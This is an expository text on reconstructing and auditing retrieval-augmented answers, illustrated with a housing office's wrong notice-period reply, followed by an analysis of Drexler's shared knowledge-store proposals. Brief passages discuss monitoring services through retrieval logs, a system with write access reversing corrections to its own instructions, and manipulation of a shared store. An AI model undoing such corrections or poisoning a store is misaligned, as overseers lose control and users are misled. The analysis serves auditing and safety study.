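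## Records needed to reconstruct an answer

In March, the housing office's assistant answers a tenant's question with "30 days [1]". She complains in October, and an auditor has to find out why she didn't get the current 60-day rule. By then the office has edited its guide, rebuilt the index and switched to a newer model. Asking the assistant again would only test the October system, so the auditor needs a record from March. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that the standard RAG design doesn't record which document versions informed an answer, so developers have to add that record.

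### What to save

| Part of the record | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Snapshot of the store | Did the office's documents contain the 60-day rule in March? |
| Versions and settings of the index and retriever | Did a change to the search cause the error? |
| Query as the system rewrote it | What did the system actually search for? |
| Ranked passages with scores | Did the new rule narrowly miss the top five, or rank 400th? |
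| Exact prompt | Which passages and instructions did the generator receive, and in what order? |
| Generator version and settings | Which model wrote the answer, and how much randomness did its settings allow? |
| Full answer | What did the tenant read, and did a length limit cut off a condition? |
| Map from claims to passages | Which passage did the assistant present as the source of "30 days"? |

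To avoid copying the whole store for every question, the office can keep each version of a document once and save a list of the versions in use as the snapshot. It can identify each version by a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if any character changes.

The rewritten query matters because many assistants turn a follow-up such as "and in my case?" into a full search query. If that step added "30 days", the search would have favoured the old guide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also lists the access filter, which restricts a search to documents the user may see. If an employee had marked the new guide as staff-only by mistake, the filter would have excluded it from a tenant's search.

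Existing logs contain some of the records needed to reconstruct an answer. *ragR* (2026) describes a software package that saves the question, the final prompt, the answer, the retrieved texts, the names of both models and the time. An auditor could see what the generator received, but the listed fields don't include scores, generation settings or a version of the store, so the auditor couldn't tell how close the new rule came to being retrieved. The record of one experiment in *RAG-Stress* (2026) also has gaps. It lacks the exact tokens of the prompts and the reason each answer stopped. Answers were limited to 20 tokens, so a reader can't be sure which ones were complete.

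The map from claims to passages needs a label showing who or what made it. In *CUE-R* (2026), the model itself generates the list of passages it "used". This list is worth saving, but it has the same weakness as a citation.

An auditor also has to trust that nobody has altered the record. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of four cloud vendors offered cryptographic proof of the origin of the documents in a store. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose linking log entries in a chain:

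hash_i = SHA-256(entry_i, hash_{i−1})

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and they would have to recompute every later hash to hide the change. A person who controls the whole log could do that, or could delete the newest entries and leave a valid shorter chain. The office should therefore regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside service. Ojewale and colleagues also want the log to record who approved each change, so the auditor could see who published the new guide and when. They acknowledge that a log shows the order of events but not what caused them.

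### Four faults behind one wrong answer

With the full record, the auditor can check the stages in order:

1. **Missing from the store.** The auditor looks for the 60-day rule in the March snapshot. If it isn't there, either nobody uploaded the guide or the program lost the sentence while cutting it into passages. To tell these apart, the snapshot has to include the original files.
2. **Present but not retrieved.** If the store contained the rule but the prompt didn't, the ranked list shows whether the retriever ranked it too low or a later step dropped it to save space.
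3. **Retrieved but not used.** The prompt contained the rule, but the model answered from memory or from another passage, such as the 2024 guide.
4. **Used but misread.** The model took its answer from the right passage but picked the wrong number.

The last two faults can produce identical records. Suppose the retrieved passage reads "The notice period was 30 days until January and is now 60 days." A model that ignored it and a model that misread it would both answer "30 days [1]". The auditor can apply the counterfactual test by changing 30 to 45 in the saved prompt and rerunning the same model. If the answer becomes "45 days", the model misread the passage. If it stays "30 days", the number probably came from memory.

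The repair depends on the fault. The office would have to add the document in the first case and fix the search in the second. It would change the instructions or the model in the third, and could delete the old number from the sentence in the fourth.

*RAGExplorer* (2026) automates a similar sequence of checks for test questions with known answers. It treats 70% of the needed evidence as enough, because systems often answer correctly with only part of it. If a question needs four passages, retrieving three would pass, even if the missing one contained the condition about one-year tenancies.

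The first fault, a gap in the store, deserves more research attention. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which draws on more than 150 papers, reports that such gaps are widespread in deployed systems but nearly absent from benchmarks, which are built on the assumption that the store contains the answer. It also tested an automatic faithfulness score from the evaluation tool RAGAS on 400 answers that experts had confirmed were unfaithful to their passages. The score flagged only 36.8% of them, so an office can't save such scores instead of the prompts.

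Search agents are harder to diagnose because one bad search changes the later ones. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) damaged one step in each run, let the agent continue, and then tried to identify the damaged step. When they corrupted the content at the second step, a language model judge identified the right step in 49% of 51 cases, and the best method in 59%. A simpler method, based on which evidence the searches had covered, attributed 96% of all failures to the first step and never found a later fault, so its 91% accuracy on first-step faults in another test doesn't show that it can locate faults. An agent's record should at least separate the documents it ranked from those it saw, as PI-SERINI's does.

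### When the same prompt gives different answers

The test with the altered number assumes the model would give the same answer if nothing changed. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, checked this assumption for seven commercial models, each reached through two services. The models read public documents about blood glucose meters and judged whether they met a requirement, quoting evidence. Suzuki sent 70 prompts five times on each of two days. The table shows how many prompts gave differing results within the first day.

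| Model and service | Verdict | Cited passages | Any part of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| gpt-6-astra, OpenAI | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| claude-opus-5-5, Anthropic | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| claude-haiku-4-5, Anthropic | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| claude-haiku-4-5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| gemini-3.8-flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |

On one prompt, claude-opus-5-5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The two opposite verdicts cited different studies in the same document. Over both days, 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service changed at least one verdict. gemini-3.8-flash was consistent within each day through both Google services but changed one or two verdicts overnight, although its name and version stayed the same.

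Most of these prompts contained whole documents. Shorter prompts of six retrieved passages are closer to ordinary RAG. With those, three of the 14 combinations gave identical output within a day, but nine still varied on nearly every prompt.

Some of this variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable one. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected a temperature of zero, and Google's models ignore the setting.

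Output can vary even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch can change the order of the additions. The resulting tiny difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones largely prevents such errors.

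Another remedy is software that makes each result independent of the batch. Suzuki ran an open model, Gemma 4, on his own server with eight requests at a time. With this software, all 350 outputs matched earlier ones, but the run was 18% slower. Without it, the output changed on 58 of 70 prompts and the verdict changed on 5. Suzuki's company sells a system built this way, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the results, but the comparison changed only one setting.

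An auditor who has to use a commercial model should therefore run both the original and the altered prompt many times. Five identical answers rule out, with about 95% confidence, only a chance above 45% that the answer changes on any given run, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. The March model may also no longer be available, because providers retire versions at a few months' notice. The saved answer would then be the only evidence of what that model wrote.

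### When the same search finds different passages

The auditor may also want to repeat the search. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of approximate index, which score only some of the passages, and found identical results in all five runs with fixed random seeds. With one common program's default settings, Suzuki got the same results from a rebuilt index only when the program added the passages one at a time in a fixed order. Searching more of the index removed the differences. Rebuilding another program's vector index identically changed the results of 3 of 33 queries. *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers* (2024) reports that an approximate index with compressed embeddings lowered the search score on biomedical questions by an average of 4% over five trials, and by up to 5.8%.

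Adding documents or changing the embedding model has a larger effect. When Wang and colleagues added 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920, about 80% of the original top 50 results remained, in the same order. Roughly the same share would be expected to remain with an exact index, because the new documents made up 20% of the enlarged store and would be expected to take a fifth of the places. Changing the embedding model affected the results more, as any two of the three models tested shared only 43 to 54% of their top 50.

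Wang and colleagues found that lower numerical precision moved the embeddings only slightly, but they didn't measure the effect on rankings. In Suzuki's system, a different graphics card slightly changed all the embeddings and the text the system read from some scanned pages. The retrieved passages then differed in 126 of 776 cases, and 34 verdicts changed. Even the BM25 ranking changed after Suzuki added a document and deleted it again, because the search program had kept the deleted document in its index.

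When a system searches the open web, nobody can restore the collection of pages as it was when the system answered. *DR Tulu* (2025) found that a search engine returned noticeably different results for the same query sent twice in quick succession, and the results differed more after a week. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep-research system the same question about cybersecurity ten times. The reports cited about 80 web addresses each, and a typical pair had only about two in common. The test covered one system and one question, and different pages may support the same claim. Still, an auditor can't expect a second run to recover the first run's sources. A page's text can also change while its address stays the same, so the record needs a copy of the text the model read.

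### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duty applies to high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these include systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An assistant that only answers questions about notice is probably not high-risk, while one that decides who qualifies for public housing might be.

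The duty doesn't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in these fields and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications and monitor how the system operates. Article 12 doesn't mention retrieved passages, prompts or citations. It requires a record of the "reference database" only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a list. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*,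 a company's compliance guide, wrongly presents this requirement as a minimum for all high-risk systems.

The general duty could still cover retrieved sources. If an outdated passage leads a high-risk system to refuse someone housing, it's hard to identify the risk without knowing which passage the system used. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* partly supports this reading of the article and recommends a unique identifier for each reference dataset. But this is an interpretation, and a provider could argue that a log of times, inputs and outputs is enough.

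The retention period may also be too short. According to BAUER GROUP, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months. An office that deleted its logs after six months would have no logs of the March answer when the tenant complained in October. The new regulation lets the EU's AI Office order companies under its direct supervision to retain data for an investigation, but such an order can't recover logs they have already deleted.

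Other laws set longer retention periods for other records. Suzuki notes that EU manufacturers of medical devices must keep technical documentation for at least 10 years, or 15 for implants. US rules on electronic records require audit trails in regulated industries. Neither set of rules requires a system to reproduce an old answer exactly.

### Keeping records and deleting personal data

A full record contains whatever the tenant typed, such as her address or the reason she is leaving, along with any personal data in the retrieved passages. If the former tenant from the 2024 sample letter asks the office to erase his details, it may also have to remove them from hundreds of saved prompts. Erasure is harder if the log is designed to reveal any alteration, because a lawful deletion breaks the chain linking its entries just as tampering would.

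The GDPR allows organisations to refuse some erasure requests, for example when another law obliges them to keep the data. An office whose assistant isn't high-risk can't use the AI Act's logging duty as grounds for refusal. The EU is negotiating changes to the GDPR, but they had not become law when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting only hashes and redacted summaries in the permanent log and keeping the full text in a separate store with stricter access. The office can then delete the text without breaking the chain. A plain hash of something short, such as a phone number, isn't safe, because anyone can hash every possible number and compare. The program should add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value together with the text.

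Once the prompt is deleted, the auditor can't rerun it with an altered number. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but it can't restore deleted text. The office can limit the loss by storing the parts of the record separately. Its housing rules contain no personal data, so it can keep their old versions, the passage identifiers and the scores for years, and delete the tenant's question much sooner. The auditor could still check whether the 60-day rule was in the store and whether the generator received it, but might no longer be able to tell whether the model ignored the rule or misread it.

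## Shared knowledge stores in proposals for AI services

The housing office keeps a store for its own assistant. K. Eric Drexler, a researcher formerly at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has proposed much larger stores that many AI systems would read from and add to. He developed the idea in several papers and essays between 2019 and 2025. These contain mostly argument and few experiments, but we can compare some of their assumptions with measurements.

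### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that general capability can come from a collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) and proposed it as an alternative to the agent imagined in much writing about advanced AI, a single system that can learn any task, pursue its own goals and improve itself. The collection is general because it includes services that develop new services. If nobody has a system for some task, these services can build and test one. They may build agents, but the process doesn't depend on an agent that rewrites itself.

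Drexler separates what a system knows from what it does. His main example is machine translation. To translate any text well, a system would have to know about chemistry, history, sport and human motives, but it would use all this knowledge for a task that ends when it returns the translated text. Broad knowledge therefore doesn't by itself give a system broad aims. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks work this way. He also warns that similar knowledge could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximise profit.

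He cites research on a Google translation system that handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters. The system gave sentences with the same meaning similar internal representations, whichever languages it was translating between. This suggests that a network can represent meaning largely independently of any one language, an idea his later proposals rely on.

The 2019 report also claims that a service can't use or pass on information it doesn't have, so an operator can restrict a service by restricting the information it receives. A second claim is that a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource won't develop its own equivalent if training puts enough pressure on it to save computation. For example, a service that can look up notice periods efficiently is unlikely to memorise them.

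Operators could learn something about a service by watching what it looks up. In Drexler's example, a service that organises food production would normally consult other services about preparing and delivering food. If it consulted one about making neurotoxins to put in food, this could trigger a warning. A retrieval log allows the same kind of monitoring, but only for knowledge the service has to look up. If the model learned about neurotoxins in training, the log will show nothing unusual.

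### Compound AI systems

By 2024, developers were building systems that partly resembled this picture. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) argued that the best AI results increasingly came from systems with several components. They defined a compound AI system as one that uses multiple interacting components to handle tasks, such as repeated calls to models, retrievers or external tools, a definition that every RAG system fits. They expected compound systems to remain the best way to get results even as models improved.

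This account explains how engineers get better performance, and it doesn't require any component to have limited knowledge. The components are often calls to one general model. In the search agent PI-SERINI, for example, the same model wrote the queries, read the documents and answered the question. An operator can restrict which documents such a model receives but can't restrict what it has already learned.

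Capabilities can also move from the surrounding system into the model. CSET's *AI System to Model Innovation*, a policy paper from Georgetown University, treats innovations in compound systems as early indicators of what leading models will be able to do. For example, developers first wrote programs that made models search repeatedly, and later trained models to do it themselves. If knowledge moves into the weights in the same way, people lose the separate store that they could read and edit.

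Drexler still expects specialisation. Writing in his online newsletter, *AI Prospects*, in June 2025, he described even the generalist as a specialised role within a larger system.

### Quasilinguistic neural representations

A collection of services needs some way to share knowledge. Drexler (2021), in *QNRs*, proposed a format for this called quasilinguistic neural representations, and he summarised it the same year in *Language for Intelligent Machines*. A QNR is a graph, which means a set of points (nodes) with links between them. Each node has an embedding where a sentence would have a word, and the links do the work of grammar. One can write it as

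G = (V, E, x), with an embedding x_v for every node v in V

Here V is the set of nodes and E is the set of links, which can have labels or embeddings of their own. Neural networks would learn to produce these graphs, so people wouldn't have to design them by hand.

The office's notice rule might become the following graph, with words standing in for the embeddings:

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
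| landlord | must give | notice |
| notice | has length | 60 days |
| notice | has form | in writing |
| 60 days | applies only if | tenancy longer than a year |

A program that finds the 60-day rule can follow a link to its condition. This improves on passages, where a badly placed cut can separate the rule from its condition. The improvement comes from the links, so a graph with ordinary words at its nodes would provide it too.

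Drexler uses embeddings because they can express more than words can. An embedding can stand for any word, but also for something hard to put into words, such as a particular face. Similarly, a graph can represent the structure of any sentence, as well as structures that no sentence has. QNRs can therefore express everything that language can and more. This argument covers only what the format allows, and Drexler acknowledges that a claim about what trained systems would achieve with it needs a longer argument. Text has an advantage with numbers, because "30 days" and "60 days" are always different strings, while an encoder may give them nearly identical embeddings.

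Drexler proposes combining entries through an approximate form of unification, an operation from logic that merges two descriptions if they are compatible. Suppose one entry requires written notice but doesn't specify how far in advance, and another requires 60 days' notice but doesn't specify the form. Unification produces one entry with both details. If one entry gives 30 days and the other 60, exact unification fails, which reveals the conflict. An approximate version that accepts similar embeddings as a match could merge the two numbers and hide the conflict. Developers could prevent this by storing numbers as ordinary values instead of embeddings.

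To show that large stores are feasible, Drexler compares two figures from 2021. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion words, while Google's translation service processed more than 30 trillion words a year, about 100 times as many. If converting text into QNRs costs about as much as translating it, a large company could convert a vast library, but the similar cost is an assumption.

### From storage to correction

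Drexler (2022), in *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, argued that a QNR store would also make AI systems easier to understand and correct. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Weights are a poor place for detailed facts. Language models have memorised things like the first 824 digits of pi, yet they make many errors that are difficult to correct. An external store can hold the details, while the weights provide skills and common knowledge.
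2. A store made of graphs will tend to contain separate units with distinct meanings, joined by distinct relationships.
3. People can therefore interpret many of these units, for instance by translating them into ordinary language.
4. Once people can find the unit for a particular fact or rule, they can change it, much as they would edit a list of statements.
5. If many systems rely on the same store, one edit can correct them all, whatever experiences or rewards shaped each system.

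Drexler connects the last step with corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. He adds that systems could use the store to learn from science, history and contained experiments, which he considers safer than each system learning by trial and error in the world.

The first step has some experimental support. Drexler cites RETRO, which uses a large retrieval store and performed comparably to GPT-3 with 1/25 as many parameters. The second step is a prediction about what training will produce, and the third and fourth depend on it.

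The fifth step has a gap that Drexler mentions in a footnote. A system can rely on a store without constantly consulting it, because developers can train the system on the store's contents for common operations, which puts the knowledge in the weights as well. If someone corrects the notice period in the store from 30 to 60 days, a system trained on the old entry may keep answering "30 days" until developers retrain it. Since developers would do this mainly for knowledge that the system needs often, editing the store could fail to correct the most important errors.

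Being able to edit a store also doesn't make a system fully corrigible. A system with write access to the store could reverse an edit, including one meant to change its own instructions. The proposal makes correction easier if the system cooperates, but ensuring that cooperation requires other methods.

### Large Knowledge Models

Drexler (2025a), in *Large Knowledge Models*, describes a more ambitious store. Language models would build a Large Knowledge Model (LKM), read from it and present its contents to people, but the LKM itself wouldn't be a chatbot. Its entries would be in latent space, the space of embeddings in which a neural network represents meaning. In *LLMs and Beyond* (2025b), Drexler argues that latent space, more than tokens or statistics, is the key to understanding current AI.

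A language model has to work out the meaning of a text again each time it reads it. An LKM would save the result. Each entry would be a separate object with its sources attached, and people could add, update or remove entries without retraining a model. Drexler contrasts these entries with the representations inside a language model, which nobody can attach a source to.

Programs would also add to the store by comparing entries, looking for contradictions and drawing conclusions, which they would save, each with a record of how it was derived. They would give more weight to claims supported by independent kinds of evidence. Drexler expects many competing stores, some private, and sees this as a safeguard against everyone depending on a single flawed source.

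An LKM could record what people claim, along with the evidence and disputes, without having to mark each entry as true. A housing store could contain both "the 2024 guide gives 30 days" and "the current guide gives 60 days" without contradiction, and a system could use the right one for each question. An ordinary text store can do this too if its passages include reliable dates and versions.

Entries become harder to check when conclusions are drawn from earlier conclusions. Suppose each conclusion uses five earlier entries. After three rounds, one conclusion can depend on 5³ = 125 original statements. Errors also accumulate. If a conclusion needs ten successive steps and each is independently right 95% of the time, all ten are right only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. Comparing entries should catch some of these errors, but Drexler gives no measurements of how many. The store would also have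 to record every input to every conclusion. Otherwise, when the office withdraws its 2024 guide, nobody could find all the conclusions that relied on it.

Several existing systems have some features of an LKM. Drexler names OpenAI's Deep Research, and his proposal would add a store that keeps and refines its findings for later use. He also mentions Large Concept Models, which work with representations of whole sentences, and methods that compress text into embeddings a language model can read directly. Both are evidence that models can process meaning in units larger than tokens, but they don't show that many systems can maintain a common store of such units.

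Co-LMLM, the language model trained to look facts up, resembles the proposal in other respects, since its entries have sources attached and it searches them with a vector instead of words. But its entries are pieces of ordinary text, which is an advantage for inspection. The published tests measure how well one model looks up facts, not how well several systems build on each other's conclusions.

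### What readers lose when the store holds embeddings

An employee of the housing office can check the office's knowledge store because it contains text. If it contained QNRs, she would open the entry on notice periods and find a graph made of lists of numbers. Drexler accepts that such entries could be opaque, but he expects their structure to make them easier to interpret. In the best case, an entry closely follows a sentence, and a model can translate it into language with some loss. Other entries might have no simple wording, but a diagram or demonstration could explain them in outline. In the worst case he considers plausible, people could recognise an entry's topic but little of its content. That would be almost useless to an auditor, because the old and new notice rules have the same topic.

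Attacks that reconstruct text from embeddings are a privacy risk for the office, but they are also some evidence that translation can work, because they show that an embedding can preserve much of a text's content. However, a reconstruction close in meaning may still get a number wrong, and a single wrong number would turn the new rule into the old one. The translator would also be a neural network, which could fill a gap with the 30 days it learned in training.

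A more basic difficulty is that if an entry contains something language can't express, the translation leaves it out and the reader can't check it. If a translation does convey everything in the entry, the store could have held the text instead, though perhaps less efficiently. Drexler partly answers this by arguing that an explanation can be a long description or an image, which may convey what a word can't. He also argues that any method for understanding ordinary neural networks should work better on QNRs. This seems reasonable, because a separate entry with a source is easier to find and delete than a fact spread across billions of weights. But this only makes QNRs easier to inspect than weights, and the office would be comparing them with plain text.

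The office could measure the loss before adopting such a store by converting all its rules into entries, translating them back, and counting how many numbers and conditions are preserved. Keeping the original text beside each entry would let an employee compare the two. Even a perfect translation wouldn't prove that other systems interpret the entry the same way, so the office should also change some entries and check whether the answers change accordingly.

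### Whether opaque knowledge moves elsewhere

A commenter on the 2022 post raised a different objection. The commenter imagined a network that performs impressively with internal representations nobody understands, and performs just as well after developers require it to store its knowledge in simple, readable graphs. The commenter inferred that the computation nobody understands would still be going on in whatever parts of the system the developers left unconstrained. A more powerful training process would be better at finding such parts, so the constraint would achieve less. The commenter still thought QNRs could help people understand broadly what an AI knows, but did not think they could support detailed guarantees.

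Drexler replied that this objection assumes one learner with one search process, whereas he has many services in mind. A system that learns to drive doesn't acquire deep knowledge of quantum physics. Developers can give each service enough capacity for its task, but not orders of magnitude more, and let it send difficult problems to other services. How they distribute data, learning and computation affects where knowledge ends up. He agreed that opaque networks would remain useful for skills such as driving or conversation, so the disagreement is about how much important knowledge would be in those networks and how much in the store.

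Experiments with small models seem to only partly support the prediction in Drexler's 2019 report that a system with an efficient outside resource won't develop an equivalent of its own. Without their stores, LMLM and Co-LMLM recalled fewer facts than ordinary models of similar size, but they still completed a third or more of the factual statements in one test.

These models also learned to use a store from the start, whereas an ordinary generator has already learned from much of the web before it receives any retrieved passages. In the experiment that changed numbers in the passages, the larger Qwen models generally answered from memory more often, so the experiment provides no evidence that larger ordinary generators rely more on the store for facts.

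The commenter's objection also covers how a system models the world, which a test with birth dates or capital cities doesn't measure. The ParamMute experiment offers a clue, because switching off the layers that contributed to remembered answers also left the model unable to solve most maths problems, so factual memory and reasoning weren't neatly separated in that model. A model trained with an external store from the start might separate them better.

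On current evidence, the objection describes today's systems better than the reply does. Drexler's reply depends on developers limiting the capacity of each service, but many now use one large general model for every task because that is easier than training a small one for each. Still, the LMLM results show that training can change where facts are stored, so the objection doesn't have to hold for every system. A useful experiment would be to train models of several sizes with the same store, then switch the store off and test both facts and skills. If larger models retained more even when lookups took little compute, the commenter's view would become more convincing.

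### Drift, control and shared errors

Another commenter noted that Drexler's post doesn't mention drift, the gradual change of meanings over time. For example, a new law might extend the word "tenant" to lodgers, and older entries would then need revision. Text has this problem too, but a store of embeddings also has to be converted or rebuilt when the embedding model changes.

A store's owner can re-embed it if they kept the text. At the slowest speed that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured on one graphics card, re-embedding a store the size of Co-LMLM's largest, with 2.2 billion entries, would take about 95 days. More cards would shorten this. But a conclusion that programs derived in latent space might never have existed as text. The owner would first have to translate it into text with the old system, which could lose some of its content. Every service trained to read the old embeddings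 would also need updating. A shared store would therefore need a common standard for its embeddings, and that standard would become harder to improve as more services used it.

Someone would also have to decide who can add entries, which sources count as evidence and who settles disputes. Drexler's 2025 essay leaves these questions largely to competition between stores. Competition gives users a choice, but outsiders still couldn't inspect a private store, and there would still be an incentive to manipulate a popular one. For example, a letting agency that got its own account of notice periods into a store would reach every service that used it. Drexler argues that combining knowledge from many sources is generally acceptable under copyright law, as with search indexes and review articles, but the essay cites no court decisions.

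A shared store also spreads errors, but they tend to be reported sooner. Suppose 1,000 housing offices each get ten questions a month about notice periods, and one in 1,000 wrong answers leads to a report. The first report of a wrong entry then comes after 1,000 wrong answers on average, which takes more than eight years if only one office has the entry and three days if all of them share it. Drexler made a similar point in 2019, arguing that each user's corrections become more valuable when many people use the same system.

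The advantage depends on how quickly someone acts on the report. If the correction takes a month, the shared store produces another 10,000 wrong answers, while the single office produces ten. Correcting the store also doesn't fix services that learned the old entry in training, and it can fix conclusions that other programs derived from the entry only if the store can trace them.

Competing knowledge stores could catch each other's errors, but only if they don't all make the same ones. If three stores each have errors in 10% of their entries, and those errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only 0.1% of entries. If all three copied from the same websites, that figure could be as high as 10%. Drexler observes that language models from the United States, Europe and China give similar answers to most factual questions, and he expects careful synthesis to keep knowledge stores similarly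 consistent with each other and with reality. The models may also agree because they learned from much of the same text. To tell independent agreement from copying, a store would have to trace each claim to its origin and count two websites that copied the same guide as one source.
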